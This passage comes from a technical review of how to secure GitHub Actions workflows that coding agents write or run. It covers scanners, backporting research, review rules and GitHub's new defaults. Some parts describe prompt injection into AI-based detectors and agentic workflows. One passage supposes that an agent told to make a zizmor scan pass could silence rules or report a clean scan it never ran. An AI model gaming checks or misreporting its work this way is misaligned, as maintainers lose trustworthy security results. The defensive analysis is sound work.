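The warning signs never decide the result alone, because many also appear in legitimate changes. Elastic's package includes 19 malicious examples modelled on real incidents and attack tools, but only four harmless ones. Its automated tests check that the text patterns fire, not that Claude's verdicts are correct. Even if Claude judged all four harmless changes correctly, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in two. Elastic gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a cost per review.

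The detector is itself open to prompt injection, for instance through a comment in the change that says the change is harmless. Elastic's announcement doesn't report any tests of this.

Trail of Bits' *Agentic Actions Auditor* is a set of written instructions that a developer loads into Claude Code, which then audits a repository's agentic workflows. The agent lists the workflow files, finds steps that call one of five known AI actions, records their triggers, permissions and settings, and checks for nine kinds of weakness. It also opens the composite actions and reusable workflows that a file calls, but only one level deep, and lists anything deeper as unresolved.

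The guide usefully tells the auditing agent not to assume a prompt is safe because it contains no `${{ }}` expression, since an outsider's text may arrive through an environment variable. It also rates a dangerous setting as low severity if no outsider's text can reach the agent in the workflow, which should reduce false alarms. However, it recognises agents by the actions they use, so it may miss those started from the command line. Trail of Bits publishes no test results or running costs for it.

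For now, it makes sense to run a static scanner on every change and have a model read the workflows that outsiders can trigger, along with any scripts they call. The scanner gives repeatable results, and the model reads few enough workflows that a person can check its findings.

### Where the checks can run

The earliest time to check a workflow is before the agent proposes the change. An agent that has drafted a workflow can run zizmor, read the line numbers and explanations, and correct the file. Commit notes from August 2026 in a code mirror at PSI, a Swiss research institute, seem to show something like this. They list runs of actionlint and zizmor on the changed workflows and end with a session number, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that a coding agent did the work. The agent can also review its own draft, since the agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually find their own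 flaws when asked to look.

Running the check in the agent's loop is convenient, but the check is easy to weaken. zizmor lets users silence a rule for a file, a line or a column, and an agent told to make the scan pass could do that instead of fixing the problem. Some rules also have to check the repositories of the actions a workflow uses. According to Packagist's *Securing our GitHub Actions workflows with zizmor*, the command-line version skips these rules unless the user enables them, so an agent could report a clean scan without having run them.

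The pull request is a better place to enforce the rules because the agent doesn't control which checks run there. Packagist describes a setup like the one for its PHP tool Composer, in which zizmor runs whenever a workflow file changes in a pull request or on the main branch. GitHub gives the job a token, so zizmor's online rules run by default. Running zizmor with `--no-ignores` would also show any findings the agent had silenced. A job that starts only when a workflow changes would still miss a new `eval` in `scripts/label.sh`, so changes to scripts that workflows call should also start it.

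A scanner in the pipeline is also third-party software with access to a token. Version 1.27.0 of zizmor had a bug that wrote any GitHub credentials it was using to its log. The scan job should therefore have a read-only token and no other secrets, and should pin the scanner like any other component.

An organisation can also scan all its repositories at once, which finds old workflows that nobody is editing. At zizmor's median speed, a laptop could scan the 41,253 workflows in the Trail of Bits collection in about an hour and a quarter. Semgrep would take about two weeks at the speed measured in the comparison, though that figure includes restarting the program for every file. Sorting the results is harder, because at its false-alarm rate on the hand-labelled sample, zizmor would raise roughly 100,000 false alarms in a collection of that size.

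Project templates can also include checks. uv-forge's *Security* describes a Python template whose workflows pass zizmor and which runs the scanner before each commit and in CI. An agent working in such a project has secure workflows to copy from, and the scanner runs even if the developer forgets to ask for it.

Flawed workflows repeat across repositories, which makes them easy to find as well as to attack. Once a team understands one flawed template, it can write a rule to detect that template and run it on every repository the team owns. For example, one rule would find all the known copies of GitHub's old `summary.yml`. After an attack on an action, zizmor's `forbidden-uses` rule can list every workflow that calls the action directly, but not those that reach it through another action.

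Searching for copies of a known misconfiguration works better when the copies are similar. People who copy a template usually keep its wording, but an agent may write the same flaw with different variable names or in a different order. A search for the exact line would miss those versions. A rule that flags any model output inside a shell command would catch most of them, along with some harmless cases that a person would have to rule out.

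## Repairing workflows and preventing new copies

A maintainer who repairs an unsafe workflow usually repairs only one copy of it. Many projects also keep release branches, older versions of the code that still receive fixes, for users who haven't upgraded. Each release branch has its own `.github/workflows/` folder, so a repair on the default branch, where development happens, doesn't change the copies on release branches. Someone has to apply the fix to those branches too, which is called backporting.

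### Fixes that stop at the default branch

Ma and colleagues measured how often that happens. They selected 1,903,191 commits that edited a workflow file, from 24,238 projects in a public collection of workflow histories. They ran the scanner zizmor on the file before and after each commit, and counted 69,865 commits as security fixes because they removed at least one finding and added none. This rule doesn't depend on the author's intent, so a commit that merely deleted a step with an unpinned action would also count.

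In June 2026 they scanned the same files on the projects' release branches, which they recognised by names such as `release/v1.x`.

| State of the release branch | Branches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw still present | 224,392 | 47.3% |
| Flaw gone | 78,907 | 16.6% |
| Workflow file not on the branch | 171,191 | 36.1% |

A branch without the workflow has nothing to repair. Among the branches that do contain it, 74.0% still had the flaw.

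Some projects have so many branches that they skew these percentages. One fix in datalens-ui, the interface code of a data visualisation tool, was missing from 2,971 branches. The share of projects with at least one unrepaired release branch, 29.6%, is a better guide to how common the problem is.

A flaw left in an old copy of a workflow file matters only if something still runs that copy. GitHub runs workflows triggered by issues and comments from the default branch, and since December 2025 it has done the same for `pull_request_target`. A workflow on an old branch that allows injection through an issue title is therefore mostly harmless. Workflows triggered by pushing code or a release tag still run from the branch itself, and these often build and publish the software. If such a workflow calls an action by a movable tag, the next release from that branch will run whatever the tag points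 to.

Movable tags are among the flaws that maintainers most often leave on release branches after fixing the default branch. Unpinned actions remained on 91.6% of release branches with the workflow after a fix on the default branch had dealt with them. The figure was 93.6% for credentials left on disk, 81.7% for excessive permissions, 66.4% for script injection and 33.0% for dangerous triggers. Maintainers may treat flaws that strangers can exploit directly as more urgent, or the fixes for those flaws may be easier to carry over.

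Many of the branches are probably abandoned. In a random sample of 600 release branches, only 53.7% of the vulnerable ones had received a commit in the previous 24 months. But activity made little difference, as 46.5% of the branches updated within the last six months were still vulnerable.

More than half of the 78,907 repaired branches lost the flaw on the same day as the default branch, probably through an automatic merge. Ma and colleagues found plausible deliberate backports on only 19,476 branches, with a median delay of 243 days, and a third of those took over a year. One project, the TypeScript framework azle, accounts for 5,581 of these backports, so it strongly affects the median. The median also excludes branches that still have the flaw, so the typical wait is longer than 243 days.

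The study doesn't separate commits by agents from commits by people, so it can't show whether agents are better or worse at finishing a repair. It does suggest that a flaw may also persist because an agent working on a release branch reads the files on that branch and could copy an unrepaired workflow from it.

### How accurate the scanner was

All of these counts depend on zizmor's findings. Two of the researchers independently judged every finding on 200 randomly chosen workflow files and looked for flaws the scanner had missed. They estimated its precision at 96.8% and its recall at 99.1%. In their comparison of nine scanners, Fares and colleagues had measured zizmor's precision at 23% and its recall at 59% for seven kinds of weakness.

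Part of the gap comes from different zizmor versions. Ma and colleagues used 1.24.1, whereas the comparison used a release from the first half of 2025. The scoring also differs. Fares and colleagues labelled weaknesses by hand under broad headings and scored pinning separately because it is much easier to detect, while the 96.8% covers all of zizmor's rules together. In a random set of workflows, most findings are probably unpinned actions, missing `permissions` lines and saved credentials, which a program can check almost mechanically.

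The high score therefore strongly supports the counts of those common flaws. It gives much less support to the 66.4% figure for script injection, which could be fairly inaccurate because zizmor reports nearly every expression inside a command.

### A tool that carries the fix over

Copying the changed lines from one branch to another seldom works. On 60.5% of the unrepaired branches, the place where the maintainer had made the fix no longer existed, because someone had renamed a job or moved a step. In addition, 34.3% of the fixes dealt with two or more kinds of flaw. The invented example below shows two branches that have diverged in the usual way.

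```yaml
# Default branch, after the fix
jobs:
  build:
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@<SHA of v4>
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
```

```yaml
# Release branch, still vulnerable
jobs:
  prepare:
    steps:
      - run: ./scripts/setup.sh
      - uses: actions/checkout@v3
```

Ma and colleagues built a program, WorkflowBP, that handles such cases. It first turns the fix into a short description of what should be true of the file, which looks roughly like this:

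```
metavariable job $J pin "build" recover uses=actions/checkout bind one

jobs.$J.steps[uses=actions/checkout]
  + uses: <sha: pin target_ref>
jobs.$J.steps[uses=actions/checkout].with
  + persist-credentials: false
```

The program then works through each release branch:

1. It compares the default branch's file before and after the fix as two trees of settings, keeps the edits that concern the flaw, and drops the rest. If the same commit also changed a build command, that change stays behind.
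2. It looks for a job named `build`. The release branch has none, so it looks for a job containing a step that only the original job ran, here the checkout step, and finds `prepare`. If two jobs fitted, it would stop and leave the decision to a person.
3. It finds the checkout step by the action the step calls, so the extra setup step before it makes no difference.
4. It adds the missing `with` block. It also asks GitHub which commit `v3` points to now and writes that commit's SHA, so the branch stays on version 3 and does not silently move to version 4.
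5. It runs four tests on the result. zizmor must no longer report the flaw or anything new in the edited parts, and actionlint must find no new errors. No untouched job may have different permissions, and every changed setting must relate to the flaw.

The permissions test covers a case that the scanner misses. According to the paper, zizmor's rule about excessive permissions is not triggered if a workflow has an explicit `permissions` block, whatever the block grants. A careless repair could therefore pass the scan by adding a block that grants too much.

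If an attacker has already moved the tag, the program will pin the attacker's commit in step 4. This is unlikely on any given day, but a maintainer repairing hundreds of branches in the week after an attack should check the SHAs.

When the program can't place an edit or the result fails a test, it calls a language model. The model gets the original fix, the release branch's file and the reasons for the failure, and writes a new description in the same notation. The model never edits the workflow directly. The program applies the description and repeats the tests, and stops after three rounds.

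The researchers tried this on 12,000 unrepaired files and compared it with other methods. A file counted as repaired only if it passed all four tests.

| Method | Files repaired |
|---|---|
| WorkflowBP with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9% |
| WorkflowBP with GPT-5.4 mini | 59.8% |
| Gemini alone, rewriting the whole file | 49.5% |
| GPT alone, rewriting the whole file | 33.7% |
| WorkflowBP without a language model | 27.4% |
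| zizmor's automatic fixes | 22.2% |
| Copying the changed lines | 18.0% |
| Updating one action, as Dependabot does | 13.0% |

The model is supposed to be a fallback for hard cases, but the program needed it for 8,709 of the 12,000 files. Without a model, the program repaired 68.6% of the files where the fix only changed existing settings, but 1.1% of those where the fix added or removed a step.

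The tests favour a tool that changes as little as possible. zizmor's automatic fixes failed on 56.4% of the files solely because they made changes unrelated to the flaw. zizmor ran with every available fix enabled, so some of those changes may have repaired other weaknesses, which a maintainer might welcome. Its 22.2% result shouldn't deter anyone from using it.

The figures for models working alone probably also understate what a current coding agent can do. Both models are small and cheap, and they had no way to look up a commit. A model can't determine from memory which SHA a tag points to today, so it tends to make one up, and the researchers rejected any patch whose SHA didn't exist. An agent with access to GitHub's command-line tool could look up the SHA. When an agent is asked to pin actions, it is safer to have a program fetch the SHA.

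A repaired workflow could pass all four tests and still fail to run. The researchers executed 17 of the repaired workflows, chosen from those they could finish in the time available, and all 17 succeeded. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in six. Each accepted repair cost less than one US cent, so cost is not an obstacle.

Maintainers' responses were less encouraging than the test results. The team chose projects with recently updated release branches and sent 176 reports, each with a patch. Maintainers confirmed 44. Of these, they had resolved 16, two by merging the patch and 14 by deleting the branch, and had fixes under review for another eight. They rejected 62, including 34 because nobody planned to maintain the branch, and did not answer the other 70. Wang and colleagues got a weaker response when they disclosed flaws in agentic workflows.

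The figure of "44 confirmed or fixed" includes two merged patches. For a maintainer with many old branches, the first step is probably to delete the unused ones, which removes the flaw along with the workflow and needs no tool. Automated backporting is most useful to the minority of projects that maintain several versions.

### Examples, instructions and review

Repairing copies one at a time is slow, so it makes sense to prevent new flawed ones too, starting with the examples that people and agents copy. GitHub corrected its `summary.yml` template in February 2026, but Wang and colleagues still found the old version in 93 workflows. The correction protects anyone who has copied the template since then, but the researchers didn't count those copies, so its benefit is unknown. The backporting result suggests that the old copies are unlikely to be fixed, because a fix that often fails to reach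 another branch of the same repository is even less likely to reach other people's repositories.

A vendor could publish the logic as a reusable workflow that projects call by reference. A correction would then reach every project that refers to the workflow by a movable tag, but so would an attacker's change. Pinning a fixed version protects a project against moved tags but also keeps it from receiving corrections automatically, so the usual compromise is to automate updates to the pinned version.

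Another place to intervene is the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Rules for workflows might look like this (an invented example):

```
When you create or edit a file in .github/workflows/:
- Use pull_request. Ask before using pull_request_target or workflow_run.
- Start with "permissions: {}" and give each job only what it needs.
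- Pass titles, comments and branch names through env, never as an
  expression inside run.
- Never write a commit SHA from memory. Look it up.
- Run zizmor. List every finding you did not fix or chose to silence.
```

The best evidence for such rules comes from application code, where Sun and colleagues found that a security instruction reduced but did not eliminate the copying of flaws. The rules above may work better than their general reminders because each describes something a scanner or reviewer can check, but that is a guess. An agent may also not follow a rule in an instruction file, and anyone who can edit the file can remove the rule.

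A project can force a human decision instead. On GitHub, a file named `CODEOWNERS` assigns paths to people, and a branch rule can then require their approval:

```
/.github/    @example-org/release-team
/scripts/    @example-org/release-team
```

The first line covers the workflows and, if it is in the same folder, the `CODEOWNERS` file. The second covers the scripts that workflows call, which a scanner of workflow files wouldn't check.

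The evidence on human review is discouraging but limited to individual cases. People approved both the Nx workflow that led to the theft of a publishing token and the Snowflake change. A reviewer who knew how GitHub's triggers and expressions work could have caught either problem, so reviewers' knowledge matters more than their number. Reviewers are also short of time. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) cites an ArmorCode survey in which 40% of 200 security and technology leaders named the backlog of AI-written code awaiting human review as their biggest software security problem. Restricting the compulsory review to two folders keeps the load small enough for one informed person.

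An agent can do some of the routine checking. Since October 2025, Copilot's coding agent has used CodeQL to scan the code it writes and has tried to fix any problems the scan finds, according to Help Net Security. CodeQL has rules for workflows, but it is unclear whether these automatic scans apply them.

### Limiting what a flawed workflow can do

Some flawed workflows will get through, so the access they give an attacker also matters. A restricted token would have kept the elementary-data attacker from changing the repository.

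The right permissions are hard to choose because they depend on what the job does. zizmor reports missing permissions but has no automatic fix for them. When Ma and colleagues had WorkflowBP repair such files, it granted `pull-requests: write` in 288 files and `contents: write` in 193, almost always by reproducing the block the project's maintainer had written. An agent that writes a new workflow has no such block to reproduce. It could start from `permissions: {}` and add a permission only when a step fails without it.

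Long-lived passwords are more useful to attackers than the token because they keep working after the job ends. GitHub says removing such credentials from pipelines is the "number one thing" projects can do against these attacks. For publishing packages, maintainers can replace them with trusted publishing, which lets them tell the registry which repository and workflow may publish. When that workflow runs, GitHub supplies a signed statement of the workflow's identity, and the registry issues a short-lived credential. The maintainer therefore doesn't have to store a password that an attacker could steal.

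Attackers often steal credentials so they can publish poisoned packages from a machine they control. Trusted publishing makes that much harder, but it doesn't help when attackers get the project's own pipeline to publish the package. The Ultralytics attackers used both methods, so removing the project's old PyPI token would have stopped at most two of their four malicious versions.

To cover the remaining route, npm added staged publishing in May 2026. A new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so control of the pipeline is not enough to publish it. Projects have to opt in, and those that release automatically several times a day may not want to.

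Pinning has the clearest record of these measures, since it protected workflows in both of the large tag attacks. But pinned workflows also become outdated. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that pinned workflows, and those that named a minor or patch version, did not get GitHub's safer checkout behaviour until someone updated them.

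Dependabot can propose those updates. Since July 2026 it has by default waited until a version is at least three days old, to give people time to notice a malicious release. Security updates skip the wait. The delay has almost no downside, but it only works if someone else installs the new version sooner and looks closely, and three days would not be enough to catch an attack that shows no signs for a week.

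### What GitHub has changed

GitHub changed Actions more between late 2025 and the end of 2026 than in the several years before. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that many of the changes alter defaults rather than just adding options. This matters for flaws that exist in thousands of copies, because a new default can protect a workflow that nobody has looked at since 2021.

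The table lists the changes that GitHub has shipped.

| Change | When | Protects existing workflows? |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request_target` always uses the default branch's workflow file | December 2025 | Yes |
| Checkout action refuses a fork's code on `pull_request_target` | June 2026, older versions later | Through a floating major tag, otherwise after an update |
| Read-only cache for triggers that outsiders can start | June 2026 | Yes |
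| Policies on who and what may start a workflow | Preview in June 2026, since generally available | Where an administrator sets one |
| Suspicious runs in public repositories wait for approval | 2026 | Yes |
| Three-day wait before Dependabot proposes a version | July 2026 | Where a project uses Dependabot for updates |
| Lockfiles for actions | October 2026 | Where the owner adds the workflow |

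GitHub announced the first change together with a stricter check on environments, which can reserve secrets for particular branches. The check used to compare an environment's branch rule with the name of the branch a pull request came from, which the contributor chooses. It now compares the rule with the reference the workflow is running on.

The checkout change reached older versions later than planned because GitHub postponed it on 15 July, a day before the scheduled date. Besides the gaps involving `git` commands and comment triggers, GitHub notes that a workflow can still fetch code from an unrelated third party's repository, because the action blocks only the fork behind the pull request.

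According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), the read-only cache applies to `pull_request_target` and any other event that people without write access can trigger, including comments and chains of workflows that begin with a fork's pull request. This restriction would have blocked the usual way of turning a minor flaw in one workflow into control of the release workflow.

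An administrator writes the policies on triggers once for a repository or a whole organisation. One rule can limit which people and apps may start workflows, and another can limit which events may trigger them. GitHub's March roadmap (2026) gives the example of an organisation that forbids `pull_request_target` altogether. GitHub checks the rules before a run begins, and an "evaluate" mode shows administrators what a rule would block before they enforce it. Such a policy blocks a forbidden trigger every time an agent uses it, whereas an instruction file can't guarantee that the agent will avoid it.

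The policies would probably not have done much against the Megalodon campaign. GitHub (2026) designed them partly for attackers who have access to a repository and edit its workflow files, but by default anyone with write access can still start a workflow, and a stolen token carries its owner's access. GitHub also holds suspicious runs until an owner approves them. This measure is aimed more directly at such cases, but its value depends on owners reviewing a run before they approve it.

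The strongest change, the default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories, uses the same policy system. GitHub moved its start from 2 November to 2 December 2026 and scheduled two-hour rehearsals on 9 and 16 November, during which affected runs would fail with an explanation. The block applies to both existing and future copies. It can also break harmless workflows that label pull requests, and a hurried maintainer may respond by allowing the trigger for the whole repository. The policy can instead allow individual workflow files, which is safer because it would still block new workflows with the same trigger.

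GitHub's March roadmap proposed storing the lockfile data in a `dependencies:` section inside each workflow, with general availability in about six months. The version that arrived after seven months keeps the commits in a separate file instead. When van Kemenade, a developer, moved a linting workflow to the new system, two lines that had ended in long SHAs became `actions/checkout@v7.0.1` and `j178/prek-action@v3.1.0`.

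Moving the commits from the workflow to a lockfile makes the workflow easier to read, but an agent that copies a line from it now gets the line without the commit that protected it. Projects can compensate by turning on GitHub's policy requiring a lockfile, which is available at repository, organisation and enterprise level. Dependabot updates the lock entry in the same pull request as the version. GitHub (2026) also reminds users to review an action before locking it.

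Other changes were still plans when GitHub published the roadmap on 26 March 2026:

| Plan | Target for general availability |
|---|---|
| Scoped secrets, available only to chosen branches, environments or workflows | About September 2026 |
| Write access to a repository no longer includes managing its secrets | June to September 2026 |
| A live record of what workflows run, sent to the owner's own systems | September to December 2026 |
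| A firewall that blocks unapproved network traffic from GitHub's runners | None given (public preview from September to December 2026) |
| Stricter, unchangeable releases for actions | None given |

As of GitHub's summer update, a technical preview of the firewall could record outgoing traffic but not block it. Scoped secrets would help most with copied workflows. A new workflow can currently reference any of the repository's secrets, but under the plan, a separate workflow added by an agent or an intruder could not use a secret tied to `release.yml`.

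### Safe defaults from a compiler

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the idea of safe defaults to workflows that run an AI agent. The author writes a file with a few settings at the top and a task in plain language below. This invented one asks for a weekly summary:

```
---
on: weekly on monday
engine: copilot
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
---
Read the issues opened in the past week and write a summary
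that groups them by topic.
```

The command `gh aw compile` turns this into an ordinary workflow file ending in `.lock.yml`, which GitHub runs. The compiled workflow has settings for permissions, pinning and network access, though the author never mentioned them. GitHub's FAQ for the tool describes the main limits. The agent gets a read-only token and none of the repository's secrets unless the author passes them in. It runs in a container, behind a firewall that allows only listed addresses. It can't create the issue itself, so it passes the text to a separate job. That job cleans the text, for instance by removing secrets and filtering links, and then creates the issue with a token limited to that purpose.

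If an author leaves out the `permissions` lines, the compiler makes the agent read-only, whatever the repository's settings allow. An author who uses the safe outputs also has no reason to paste the model's answer into a shell command, as GitHub's old `summary.yml` did.

Copying then helps maintainers, since everyone who uses the tool gets the same limits whether or not they have heard of prompt injection. Wang and colleagues found far fewer exploitable workflows among actions with a built-in restriction on who could start them, which is some indirect evidence that these limits would matter. They did not test the compiler's own limits against real attacks.

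The example also shows which default authors are likely to loosen. In a public repository, the tool shows the agent only content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. A weekly summary would therefore omit issues from everyone else, including most of the bug reports on many projects. The documented solution for sorting issues is to set `min-integrity: none`, which lets the agent read text from strangers. Authors will loosen this limit in the workflows that strangers can influence most. The other limits still apply, so a successful injection in this example should achieve little more than a misleading summary, unless the author has loosened those too.

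The tool also covers only part of the problem, because GitHub recommends conventional workflows for builds, tests and deployments. A developer who asks an agent to "add CI" therefore gets an ordinary YAML file with none of these limits.

A shared compiler can spread a bad default just as widely. GitHub has already retired releases 0.68.4 to 0.71.3 of the tool because of a billing fault and asked users to upgrade as soon as possible. If the fault had been a hole in the separation between the agent and the writing job, every workflow compiled with those releases could have had it. An attacker with one working exploit could then have found targets by searching for file names ending in `.lock.yml`.

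One command regenerates a compiled workflow file, but somebody has to run it in each repository. Edits to the plain-language task take effect on the next run, but changes to triggers, permissions and network rules require recompiling the file. Dependabot opens pull requests when the tool's own actions have newer versions, but GitHub tells users to run the compiler instead of merging them. A repository where nobody recompiles the file keeps the old settings, and so does every release branch that holds an earlier compiled copy.

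The compiler can also have trouble pinning actions when an agent runs it. To pin an action, the compiler has to look up on GitHub which commit a tag points to, and the request can fail when the token has few permissions, as the Copilot coding agent's does. The compiler saves earlier results in `.github/aw/actions-lock.json` for these cases, and projects should commit that file so that an agent can compile with the same pins as a person.

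On its project page, GitHub advises close supervision and adds, "Use it with caution, and at your own risk." Maintainers should therefore read the compiled file as well as the plain-language one, at least the first time and after each upgrade, because the compiled file contains the permissions and pins that GitHub will apply.
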